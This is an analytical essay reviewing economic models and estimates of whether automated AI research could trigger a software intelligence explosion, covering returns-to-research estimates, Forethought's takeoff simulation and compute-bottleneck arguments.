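|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, low end | 0.727 | 57 years | 4 years |
| Computer vision, high end | 2.094 | 3 months | 8 months |
| Reinforcement learning, low end | 0.380 | about 450 million years | about 210 years |
| Reinforcement learning, high end | 2.708 | 2 months | 7 months |
| Language models, low end | 1.069 | 13 months | 17 months |
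| Language models, high end | 3.212 | 2 months | 7 months |

The modeled durations are similar at the high ends of the estimates, even though r varies there from 2.1 to 3.2, but they differ widely at the low ends. A duration of 450 million years means that software would stall long before a million-fold gain.

The estimates for language models are the ones that imply a short takeoff. Across the whole interval for r, the takeoff lasts 2 to 13 months without crowding and 7 to 17 months with a λ of 0.3. The central estimate of 1.9 gives 3 and 9 months, respectively. However, each column only shows how the duration varies with r for an assumed λ, not one that Ho and Whitfill estimated. They estimated λ and β jointly, and a low r can come from a low λ, a high β or both. A proper calculation would compute a duration for each plausible pair of values and report the spread.

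The interval also understates the uncertainty, because it describes what one growth rate implies if the growth equation is right and the paper count measures effort correctly. Erdil and colleagues say the same of their own intervals, and add that they have too little data to test whether the equation fits at all.

### What goes into the 17-month figure

Chan and colleagues estimate that a tenfold acceleration would take about 17 months, using the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields (a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01). They add up nine doublings, which take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months, so the first two account for nearly half of the total.

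The result depends heavily on r. With λ still at 1.40, progress becomes ten times faster after 27 months if r is 1.2, the lowest of the central estimates, and after 11 months if r is 1.9, the highest. If r is at the bottom of the language-model interval, reaching that speed takes five and a half years.

The choice of λ matters at least as much, and the evidence for it is the weakest. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1, such as the 1.40 used here, unrealistic. They hope the ratio of λ to β is still about right, even though the data can't determine λ and β separately. But the 17-month figure uses the difference between λ and β, which could be wrong even if the ratio is right.

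If the ratio is right and λ is 1, a tenfold acceleration takes 23 months and requires software to improve about 4,000-fold, compared with 370-fold in the original calculation. If λ is 0.3, it takes six years and requires a trillion-fold improvement. Software might well reach its physical limits before improving that much, in which case progress would never become ten times faster, even though r started well above 1.

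Chan and colleagues take the starting pace of software progress from a different source than r. Ho and Whitfill use a rate of about threefold a year for language models, which is a doubling every 7.6 months, while Chan and colleagues use a more recent estimate of 4.5 months. With 7.6 months, their calculation would give 29 months instead of 17. Using the faster pace throughout would instead shorten the result, because it would also raise r. If software doubled every 4.5 months over the years in which Ho and Whitfill counted papers, the same research effort achieved more than they assumed, and r is higher than they estimated. An error in the measured pace of software progress therefore affects both the starting doubling time and r.

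Tadepalli finds a similar dependence in a model that treats efficiency and capability separately. In simulations that draw each parameter from its plausible range, an intelligence explosion occurs 49 percent of the time. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether it occurs, more than uncertainty about any other parameter does.

### Which way the errors point

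An error in the measured growth of software or effort directly affects the estimate of r. For the language-model estimate to fall from 1.9 to 1, effort would have to have grown almost twice as fast as estimated from the paper count. That would be a large error, but not an absurd one, because the number of papers only loosely tracks the work that produces better models.

#### Effort that the count misses

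A count of language papers misses research in other fields that improved language models. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, uses "residual connections," an idea that owes much to computer vision research. Bloom and colleagues ran into the same problem when they looked for industries to study. They had good data on the falling price of light, but generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall, and they saw no way to count the research behind all three.

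Leaving out work in other fields biases the estimate of r only if that work grew at a different rate from the work counted. New fields tend to grow quickly because they start small, so a narrow count usually overstates the growth of effort and understates r. A broad count overstates r if it includes a large, slow-growing body of work that contributed little. For example, including all of computer vision in the count for language models would add many papers with no bearing on language models.

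Paper counts also miss the people who build and train models without publishing. Ho and Whitfill tried to include this work by measuring inputs at OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They weighted compute at two-thirds, in line with its share of research spending, and labor at one-third. With software improving threefold a year, these figures imply an r of about 0.96.

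Changing the measure of effort halves the estimate, taking it below the threshold. Assuming no crowding and one doubling a month at the start, the time to a million-fold gain rises from three months to a little over two years. Ho and Whitfill think the OpenAI figures probably put r too low, because they leave out academic research, which OpenAI draws on and which has grown more slowly. But ideas from outside the leading companies may contribute less than their number suggests, since nobody knows whether they work at the scale of the largest models until someone with enough compute tries them.

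The estimate of r may also depend on whether papers or authors are counted. Erdil and colleagues counted authors. Ho and Whitfill refer to papers, but Chan and colleagues describe the same data as counts of authors. If researchers now publish more papers each than they used to, the number of papers grows faster than the number of researchers, so counting papers gives a lower r.

#### One average growth rate

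An average over several years hides whether progress was speeding up or slowing down, and therefore whether the estimate of r is too low or too high. Progress in chess was slowing down, so dividing growth rates overstated r. In AI, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* documents a clear acceleration in several measures of performance around the 2024 release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If software efficiency accelerated too, estimates of r that assume a constant rate of progress are too low.

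The acceleration in AI capability shows up in benchmarks for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and may not extend to other tasks. Capability also depends on how much computing power companies use, so it can improve faster even if software doesn't.

#### The wrong kind of efficiency

The standard model needs a measure of how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. Computer vision data instead measure the compute needed to train a system, and reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs in order to learn. Epoch AI notes that neither matches the model exactly, so an r of 1 in these fields is not a precise boundary between acceleration and slowdown.

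The cost of running AI models may be falling faster than the cost of training them. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though cheaper hardware explains part of the decline. If the same research effort improves running efficiency faster than training efficiency, r for the size of the AI workforce is higher than the published figures. Most estimates also leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run and better tools around the model, which would raise r further.

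The mismatch involves more than undercounting. Cheaper training gives a company better AI researchers rather than more of them, and Ho and Whitfill suspect that the returns to intelligence could be very high. They also point out that intelligence might have grown much more slowly than efficiency, in which case using it as the measure of research output would give a lower r.

#### Gains that depended on more hardware

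The strongest reason to expect a lower r is that hardware grew rapidly throughout the period the estimates cover. Some of the measured software progress may have depended on that growth, which would be absent in a takeoff on fixed hardware. Ho and Whitfill's correction for experimental compute would bring all of their central estimates below 1.

Growing hardware can also distort the measurement of software, because some algorithms help large systems much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. The design counts as two doublings of software when measured at the larger scale, but a company that stayed at the smaller scale would gain only 10 percent.

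Davidson concludes that this weakens the case for an explosion only slightly, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the scale of training doesn't change much in that time. But this is a guess about companies' internal records, and the public estimates of r use other data. The computer vision estimate, for example, averages over ten years, so growing hardware could inflate it far more.

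The biases in how effort is measured and in the kind of efficiency measured mostly suggest that r is higher than the paper counts imply. The hardware biases suggest that it is lower, and there is no good reason to expect the two groups to cancel. The hardware problem looks like the largest, because hardware grew throughout the period studied and a takeoff driven by software alone would lack that growth. Even a large upward correction for missed academic work might not offset this.

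### Could experiments settle it?

Ho and Whitfill believe that researchers have already learned most of what they can from the historical data, and that experiments are now the best way to learn more. For example, they propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher improves the software. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, AI researchers could make progress with experiments that use little compute.

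Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better training data. If most of it does, they would think an explosion less likely, although AI systems might be able to improve the data themselves, for example by filtering it or generating new problems.

Random assignment would address a weakness shared by all the historical estimates. Effort and software have grown together, so we can't tell from the data what would have happened if only one had grown. An experiment could measure crowding directly by giving the same problem to teams of different sizes. Measuring β this way would be much harder, because the rise in difficulty only becomes visible after software has improved many times over, and few experiments last that long.

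The other obstacle is cost. Testing whether a result holds at the scale of the largest models requires training one, which only a few companies can afford. Ho and Whitfill accept that this severely limits who could do the work, and they do not expect experiments to resolve the question. Some of the cheaper experiments may also add little to what researchers already learn from ordinary machine-learning work about which methods scale.

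AI companies already hold some of the missing data. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Davidson asks companies to publish their measurements of algorithmic progress. With these records, researchers could estimate r using actual research inputs instead of paper counts, and a series as detailed as the one for Stockfish instead of average growth rates.

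## Forethought's simulation: from a median r of 1.2 to a spread of outcomes

Historical estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so no single value gives a useful forecast of how long a takeoff would last. Forethought instead simulated many takeoffs, drawing r and three other inputs at random from plausible ranges. In 57 percent of the runs, at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace fit into a single year, and in 18 percent at least ten years did. The median r in these runs, 1.2, comes from several rough adjustments to a historical estimate. One of them doubles the estimate to account for gains in capability. Without it, the median would be 0.6, and a million-fold gain in software would take about five years instead of six months.

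The simulation builds on Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that an accelerating loop was plausible. Their worked example starts with software doubling once a month and ignores crowding. With r at 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. With r at 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows in that case, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. They very roughly estimate that the best AI systems improve about that fast today from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

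Eth and Davidson also thought people might hold progress close to the threshold. Governments could restrict AI research when progress seemed too fast and relax the restrictions when it seemed too slow, much as they did with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Their best guess for r was between 1 and 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because the amount of hardware would stop growing in the scenario. The geometric midpoint of the lowered range is 1. Five months later, Davidson and Tom Houlden published the simulation with a more detailed estimate of r.

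### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

| Step | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Companies improve models after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stays fixed | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

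Forethought starts from Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer vision, which it considers the best data on the question. A preliminary estimate for language models was somewhat higher, but Forethought did not adjust for it. The earlier paper also includes a rough check on algorithms in general, inside and outside AI. In the median family of algorithms, efficiency on large problems improved 28 percent a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, which Forethought treats with great caution.

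The largest adjustment is the doubling for capability, which reflects the value of better AI researchers rather than more of them. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that a model trained with twice the effective compute helps as much as 1.2 doublings of the workforce, and studies of human productivity suggest 2 doublings. The more efficient model also takes less compute to run, which adds another half doubling. The totals are 1.7 and 2.5 doublings, and Forethought uses 2.

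The next increase in r accounts for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and tools around the model. The earlier paper cites an analysis in which single techniques often improved performance in a particular area as much as using five times more training compute. But such techniques may run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same, so Forethought raises r by only 45 percent.

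The remaining steps lower r. Forethought lowers it by only a quarter to account for the end of growth in experimental compute, because it thinks the most informative experiments are about as large as the training runs of leading models. Those runs have grown along with the hardware, so companies can't run many more experiments of that size than before. Ho and Whitfill's correction for the same problem is much larger.

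Forethought next reduces r to account for algorithms that help only at larger scales of hardware. To estimate the size of this reduction, it compares two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, found a doubling time of 16 months. Forethought multiplies r by the ratio of the two, 9/16.

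The two measurements also differ in method and in the years they cover, so their ratio could reflect more than the scale of hardware. The ratio comes from image recognition, and the effect could be larger in language models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from scaling up a handful of innovations that help more at larger scales.

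The last step accounts for software progress between 2025 and full automation. Forethought assumes that software in 2025 could still become about ten billion times (ten factors of ten) more efficient, and that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. Each factor of ten therefore lowers r by 0.17 from its starting value of 1.7. Forethought expects about three factors of ten by 2030, bringing r down to 1.2. If AI systems took over all research after only one factor of ten, r would still be about 1.5.

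### How much the median depends on each step

The increases multiply r by 2.9 in total and the reductions multiply it by 0.3, so r ends up close to its starting value. It is only 20 percent above the threshold, and an error of that size in any single step could move it below.

The capability adjustment is the easiest to test, because Forethought gives both figures behind it. Changing the adjustment from 2 to 1.7 gives a median r of 1.02, and changing it to 2.5 gives 1.5. With the other inputs at their median values, the simulation's equations give a million-fold gain in a little over eight months at 1.7 and in four and a half months at 2.5. Leaving the adjustment out gives an r of 0.6 and a takeoff of about five years.

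Leaving out the effect of more capable researchers would be too pessimistic, since they surely speed up progress. But the size of this effect is largely a guess, and Davidson later found a reason to think the simulation sets it too high. The simulation's assumptions imply that a tenfold increase in effective training compute makes researchers' progress about four times faster. When he recalculated the speedup from a survey of AI researchers, he got a factor of 2.2, though some of the gap came from differences in what the two calculations counted.

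Forethought also estimated r from running costs alone, to avoid putting a number on capability, and still thought r was fairly likely to be above 1. However, that estimate leaves out all three reductions, which together multiply r by about 0.3. An estimate made without them has to be above 3.4 for the final figure to exceed 1.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. The five steps together multiply r by 0.86, so starting from the chess estimate of 0.83 gives 0.7, and starting from Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models gives 1.6. Both results are rough because the correction for hardware scale uses data on image recognition. They are still about as far apart as the historical estimates were before adjustment.

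### Simulating a takeoff one doubling at a time

The simulation is short enough to write down in full. It tracks how long each doubling of software takes, and after each one it updates the doubling time and r:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(λ(1/r − 1))

next r = current r − (starting r) / (number of doublings between full automation and the limit)

The first line is the standard model under full automation. The second line adds a limit to how good software can become, so r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

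Each run needs four inputs, which Forethought draws independently.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of progress left before the limit | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Crowding exponent, λ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The simulation samples three of the inputs log-uniformly, so r is as likely to fall between 0.4 and 0.8 as between 0.8 and 1.6. It samples the distance to the limit, measured in years, uniformly across its range.

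#### The initial speed-up

Forethought defines full automation as replacing each human researcher at an AI company with 30 AI systems, each as capable as the researcher and thinking 30 times as fast. This increases the amount of research labor 900-fold. The definition falls between two others that could have been used, replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI system or with a million much better ones, which would lead to very different initial speed-ups.

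Progress speeds up far less than that. In a survey, five AI researchers guessed that such a workforce would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of progress, software alone would have to improve 10 times faster. When the same researchers considered each source of acceleration separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a factor of 28.

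Forethought's own equation gives a 15-fold increase in pace. Having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace only 2.8-fold, because of crowding and limited compute. Thinking 30 times faster raises it 5.5-fold, because a faster researcher still needs compute but doesn't add to the crowding. Forethought's median estimate is lower, at 8-fold, because Forethought expects weaker AI systems to have already made the easiest improvements by then.

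#### The limit to software

The distance to the limit is the most speculative input. Forethought begins with the human brain, which performs perhaps 10^24 calculations in its first 30 years of learning. If training the first AI system capable of full automation takes 10^28 calculations, that system learns about 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Allowing for uncertainty, Forethought puts this gap at between 100 and 1 million times.

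Forethought then estimates how far human learning falls short of the best possible. People live too briefly to learn from as much data as a brain of their size could use, which might account for a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the physical constraints of biology 3 to 100. Four smaller items cover time spent on irrelevant subjects, natural differences between people, better learning algorithms and better coordination. Multiplying the low guesses gives about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 14. Forethought lowers the top figure to 10 orders of magnitude because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains may overlap.

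The two gaps add up to between 6 and 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace of one factor of ten a year. That would far exceed the largest gain in training efficiency that Epoch AI has documented, which is about a hundredfold over three years.

### The results

Forethought reports its results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, and assumes that software and compute each contributed half of that progress. With software doubling every three months, a year of overall progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings, and three years equal 24. The million-fold gain in software used throughout these comparisons is 20 doublings, or two and a half years of overall progress. A million-fold rise in *effective compute* equals about six years, because each doubling of effective compute counts as roughly two doublings of software.

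The table compares the simulation's results with a simpler case in which, after the initial speed-up, software grows at a steady exponential rate until it reaches the limit. Any difference between the columns therefore comes from r and how it changes.

| Progress and time | Simulation | Steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years within one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 3 years within four months | 41% | 21% |
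| At least 10 years within one year | 18% | 10% |
| At least 10 years within four months | 12% | 0% |

The figures for steady growth follow from the ranges of the inputs. For example, fitting three years of progress into one year requires software to improve six times faster than before, and the initial speed-up is at least that large 60 percent of the time. Fitting them into four months requires a speed-up of at least 18-fold, which occurs 21 percent of the time.

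The best-known result, a nearly 60 percent chance of three years of progress in one year, is almost the same without any acceleration, because the runs that reach the mark with a high r and a small initial speed-up are nearly offset by those that miss it with a low r and a large speed-up. Acceleration matters much more for the extreme outcomes. It roughly doubles the chance of fitting three years of progress into four months, and ten years can't fit into four months without it.

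These percentages refer to the fastest stretch of each run, which can begin some time after full automation. A run that starts slowly and speeds up later still counts toward the total, so people may have more warning than the figure suggests. The simulation also assumes that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe, and that compute doesn't grow. A pause would make the takeoff longer, and more compute would make it shorter. In a variant where companies have to retrain their models from scratch, the results change by at most two percentage points.

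Forethought concludes only that, averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be more than 3 times faster than today and might be more than 10 times faster, but would not be 30 times faster without a major change in how AI works. Fitting 30 years of progress into one would require software to improve by 30 factors of ten, far beyond even the most generous estimate of the limit.

### How much of the spread comes from r

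Forethought shows the effect of r with runs at 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4, and varies the initial speed-up and the limit in the same way. The table gives the time to a million-fold gain, calculated from the simulation's equations, when one input changes and the others stay at their medians.

| Input | Low value | Median | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| r: 0.6, 1.2, 2.4 | 5 years | 6 months | 3 months |
| Initial speed-up: 2, 8, 32 | 25 months | 6 months | 7 weeks |
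| Years left before the limit: 6, 11, 16 | 7 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Crowding exponent: 0.15, 0.3, 0.6 | 7 months | 6 months | 5 months |

r accounts for nearly all of the long takeoffs. Halving it from the median makes the takeoff ten times as long, while doubling it only cuts the time in half. At the ends of Forethought's full range, 0.4 and 3.6, the takeoff lasts about a century and about two and a half months.

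The initial speed-up rescales the whole takeoff. Among takeoffs that last less than a year, it affects their length more than r does. With r at 1.2, raising the initial speed-up from 8 to 32 shortens the takeoff from six months to seven weeks.

Even in the median run, most of the speed comes from the initial jump. Because r starts only slightly above 1 and falls with every doubling, it drops below 1 after about 15 doublings. By then progress is only a third faster than at the start, and after that it slows. The million-fold gain takes about six months. It would take seven and a half months if growth stayed steady, so the feedback loop saves about six weeks. If r stayed at 1.2, the gain would take five and a half months.

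#### The 60 percent chance of acceleration

Forethought reports a roughly 60 percent probability that progress would accelerate after the initial jump. This follows from the range it chose for r. If r is log-uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 3.6, the probability that it exceeds 1 is 58 percent. If the median is 0.9 instead of 1.2 and the top of the range is still nine times the bottom, the probability falls to 45 percent. With a median of 0.6, it falls to 27 percent.

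The probability of acceleration depends less on the width of the range for r than on its center. If Forethought had allowed r to vary only by a factor of two in each direction, the probability would be 63 percent. Whether acceleration is more likely than not therefore depends almost entirely on whether the median is above 1, and the estimate of the median isn't precise enough to settle that.

One of Forethought's variants uses a higher r and begins before full automation, when AI systems speed up research by only 10 percent. The boost then grows over five years. Because this version simulates the software progress made during that time, Forethought drops the final reduction in r and uses a median of 1.7. It also adds three years to the distance to the limit. The chance of three years of progress in one year rises only from 56 to 59 percent, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year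 rises from 17 to 32 percent. These increases come from the higher r and the more distant limit. Davidson explained that gradual automation would make the takeoff less dramatic if the inputs stayed the same.

#### The limit and the fall in r

The distance to the limit barely affects the time to a million-fold gain, but it largely determines whether ten years of progress is possible. In a comment on Forethought's post, Lukas Finnveden separated the effect of the limit from that of r by changing one input at a time. Without any limit, the chance of ten years of progress within one year rises from just under 20 percent to about 60 percent, close to the probability that r is above 1. With r fixed at its highest value, the chance is also about 60 percent, close to the probability that the limit is more than ten years of progress away. Multiplying these two probabilities gives 36 percent, and Finnveden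 got 33 percent from the simulation when r kept its starting value until software reached the limit.

The gap between 33 percent and the published 18 percent comes from the assumption that r falls steadily, which has little evidence behind it. Forethought notes that returns could hold up until software is close to its limit, or collapse much earlier if further improvements need huge experiments. Davidson told Finnveden that he leaned toward an earlier collapse. If r starts at 4 and the limit is 15 factors of ten away, the simulation keeps r above 1 for more than 11 of them, whereas he thought it could well drop below 1 after a few. If he is right, the simulation overestimates the chance of very large gains.

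An error in the limit could instead lead the model to underestimate the chance of very fast progress. When Davidson reran the model with the upper end of the estimated gap between human learning and the best possible learning raised by six orders of magnitude, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed.

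### Is the precision misleading?

One reader objected that the model was "far more detailed than its inputs are known." For example, Forethought guesses that better data could make learning 3 to 300 times more efficient, but the reader saw no argument against a factor of 3,000 or 3 million. The reader worried that the equations and percentages would lead people to greatly overestimate the evidence behind the forecast, and that they might make important decisions as a result.

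Davidson replied that the model is only four lines long. The paper runs to 40 pages because it estimates each input in several ways. He argued that leaving out the simulation wouldn't remove the guesswork, but would make it harder to see what the guesses imply and harder for others to try their own. He agreed that the limit was especially uncertain. He had estimated it partly by asking people with relevant expertise to guess the size of each possible gain and having others review the results. He conceded that the true uncertainty was much larger than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic takeoffs more likely. He also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim and added warnings about guesswork.

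Davidson is right that the model is useful for working out the consequences of a set of assumptions, and it is simple enough that Finnveden could explain the main results in a few sentences. The reader is also right that the percentages measure only the authors' uncertainty about the inputs, not the chance that the model is wrong. Forethought acknowledges part of this problem. The simulation assumes smooth progress, so it leaves out the possibility that AI systems discover a radically better approach, or that today's methods stop working soon after full automation. Both the shortest and the longest takeoffs are therefore more likely than the simulation suggests.

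## Computing hardware: how a second input moves the threshold

AI researchers need computing hardware to test their ideas, and a takeoff driven by software alone would add researchers without adding hardware. If hardware accounts for two-thirds of the input to research, r has to be above 3 instead of 1 for software progress to accelerate. The highest central estimate of r is 1.9. With r at 1.9 and no crowding, accounting for hardware lengthens the modeled takeoff from three months to eight years. But if the world's stock of AI chips kept growing as fast as it has since 2022, the takeoff would take two years instead of eight.

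### Experiments as well as ideas

Machine learning researchers can seldom tell in advance whether a new algorithm will work, so they train a model with it and look at the result. A million automated researchers would have to share the chips on which they run these tests. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, calls this constraint the best objection to an accelerating software loop. Skeptics grant that automated researchers would use the chips more carefully, but argue that once every experiment is as efficient as it can be, the growing difficulty of finding improvements would slow progress down again.

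The standard model counts only the chips that run AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the compute for experiments and for training new models as separate inputs, either of which could run short. Tadepalli leaves both out, so his 49 percent chance of an explosion applies only if neither limits research.

Ho and Whitfill correct r for experiments by writing research effort as a product of compute, K, and labor, L:

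E = K^(2/3) · L^(1/3)

Under this formula, called Cobb-Douglas, a 1 percent rise in labor alone raises effort by a third of a percent. The exponents come from how AI companies split their research spending between compute and wages. A company that spends its budget well gets as much research effort from its last dollar of compute as from its last dollar of wages. Under this formula, that happens when each input's share of spending equals its exponent. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute's share is between 59 and 75 percent, and use two-thirds.

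When software doubles on fixed hardware, the AI workforce doubles but effort rises by only a third of a doubling. This cuts r to a third of its value, so the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.63. The table shows how this affects a million-fold gain in software that starts at one doubling a month. Here λ measures crowding alone, so its value of 0.6 corresponds to Forethought's usual 0.3, which already includes an allowance for compute.

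| r before correction | r after | Duration before, λ = 1 | Duration after, λ = 1 | Duration before, λ = 0.6 | Duration after, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (lowest central estimate) | 0.4 | 8 months | 240 years | 11 months | 25 years |
| 1.9 (language models) | 0.63 | 3 months | 8 years | 5 months | 4 years |
| 3.2 (top of the language-model interval) | 1.07 | 2 months | 17 months | 3 months | 18 months |

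Only the very top of the interval for language models stays above the threshold. The exact share of compute hardly changes this. If the share is 59 percent, the uncorrected r must be above 2.4 for the corrected value to stay above the threshold, and if it is 75 percent, above 4. Forethought made a much smaller correction for the same problem in its simulation, lowering r by a quarter.

The correction's weak point is its assumption that the exponents stay constant. They describe companies that employ a few thousand people, but the correction applies them to a workforce of millions that then grows a million-fold. If labor became that plentiful, researchers might find ways to need fewer experiments, or nearly all of them might end up waiting for chips.

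### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists describe these possibilities with a more general formula, which has a constant elasticity of substitution:

E = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight γ reflects how much compute matters at the starting point, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute caps the pace of research no matter how many researchers a company adds. When σ is 1 and ρ is 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

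The threshold for acceleration depends on σ. When σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in the standard model. When σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's share must be above 1, which is Ho and Whitfill's correction. When σ is below 1, no value of r is high enough, because effort stops growing once it nears the ceiling. Growth could then keep accelerating only if improvements became easier to find as software improved, but in that case a constant number of human researchers would already be enough for an explosion.

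These thresholds describe the long run, and a high ceiling might not matter until software had improved enormously. Davidson calculates the ceiling for different values of ρ, giving compute and labor equal weight. The last two columns of the table below extend that calculation to takeoff durations, assuming an r of 1.9 (before any correction), no crowding and software that was doubling every 4.5 months under human researchers. They also assume unlimited AI labor from the first day, so no real takeoff with these parameters could be faster.

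| ρ | σ | Maximum speed-up | Shortest time to a 1,000-fold gain | Shortest time to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times | 7 years | 260 years |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times | 14 months | 46 years |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times | 2 weeks | 17 months |

A small change in ρ can make the difference between months and decades, but nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. Epoch AI borrowed one from US manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval (2014) put σ between labor and capital at 0.7, and argued that complementarity of this strength would end an acceleration before software had improved tenfold. The first row of the table shows a similar result. Progress would start six times faster than before, but growing difficulty would return it to its old pace after a 27-fold gain.

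The ceiling also depends on γ. If compute's weight is two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's correction, a ρ of −0.2 caps the speed-up at about 8 times instead of 32.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study how the companies responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their budgets rose. This suggests that compute and labor are substitutes. If they were complements, compute's share would have shrunk, because the companies would have had little use for more compute without more people. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66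 after allowing for errors in the data.

But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and those became more expensive because the models grew faster than compute got cheaper. So Whitfill and Wu also ran the analysis with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is compatible with zero, which would make experiments and labor perfect complements. Extra researchers would then contribute nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments.

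The same data therefore support an explosion under one definition of the input and rule it out under the other. Whitfill and Wu say it is not obvious which definition is correct. The regression results count against the raw-compute version. If that version were right, adding the size of training runs should have left the estimate roughly unchanged, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to below zero. The other version could also be wrong.

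The data are a bigger problem than the choice between the two regressions. No company publishes its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The second regression can therefore test only whether headcount moved with wages and compute prices at a given scale of training, which is weak evidence about how experiments and labor combine. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and some of the wages come from job postings.

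Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks mostly repeat the split between the two estimates. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gives 2.30 and −0.01. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the first estimate to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but the estimate has moved from above 1 to below it, where the research speed-up has a ceiling. It is only about one standard error below 1, and with equal weights on the two inputs the ceiling would be roughly 300 times, so research could still become extremely fast for a while.

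### Could experiments get cheaper?

Davidson thinks estimates from the rest of the economy exaggerate how much limited compute would slow AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas a takeoff would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure what happens when a business hires more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every employee of an AI company were as good as its best. Complementarity also looks weaker over longer periods, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganize around a plentiful input. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize in days or weeks.

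Under the formula, published estimates of ρ, which run from −1.2 to −0.15, imply that even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could make progress at most about 2 to 100 times faster. Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because such researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the bad ones early and optimize each part of the process. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgment, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and a skeptic could accept a low ceiling instead. His conclusion also depends on the formula's equal weights. If compute's weight is two-thirds, a ceiling of 30 requires a ρ of about −0.12.

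Davidson's most important argument is that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same compute. If they halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments with models of that ability. If the number of experiments doubled whenever software did, both inputs to research would double together. Effort would then double whatever the value of σ, and the threshold would return to r = 1.

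Partial savings would help too. If each doubling of software adds s doublings to the number of experiments, the condition for acceleration under the Cobb-Douglas formula becomes r · (1/3 + 2s/3) > 1. With r at 1.9, s has to be above 0.29, which means 22 percent more experiments for each doubling of software. With r at 1.2, it has to be above 0.75, or 68 percent more. So Ho and Whitfill's correction reverses the result for language models only if better software does very little to increase the number of experiments.

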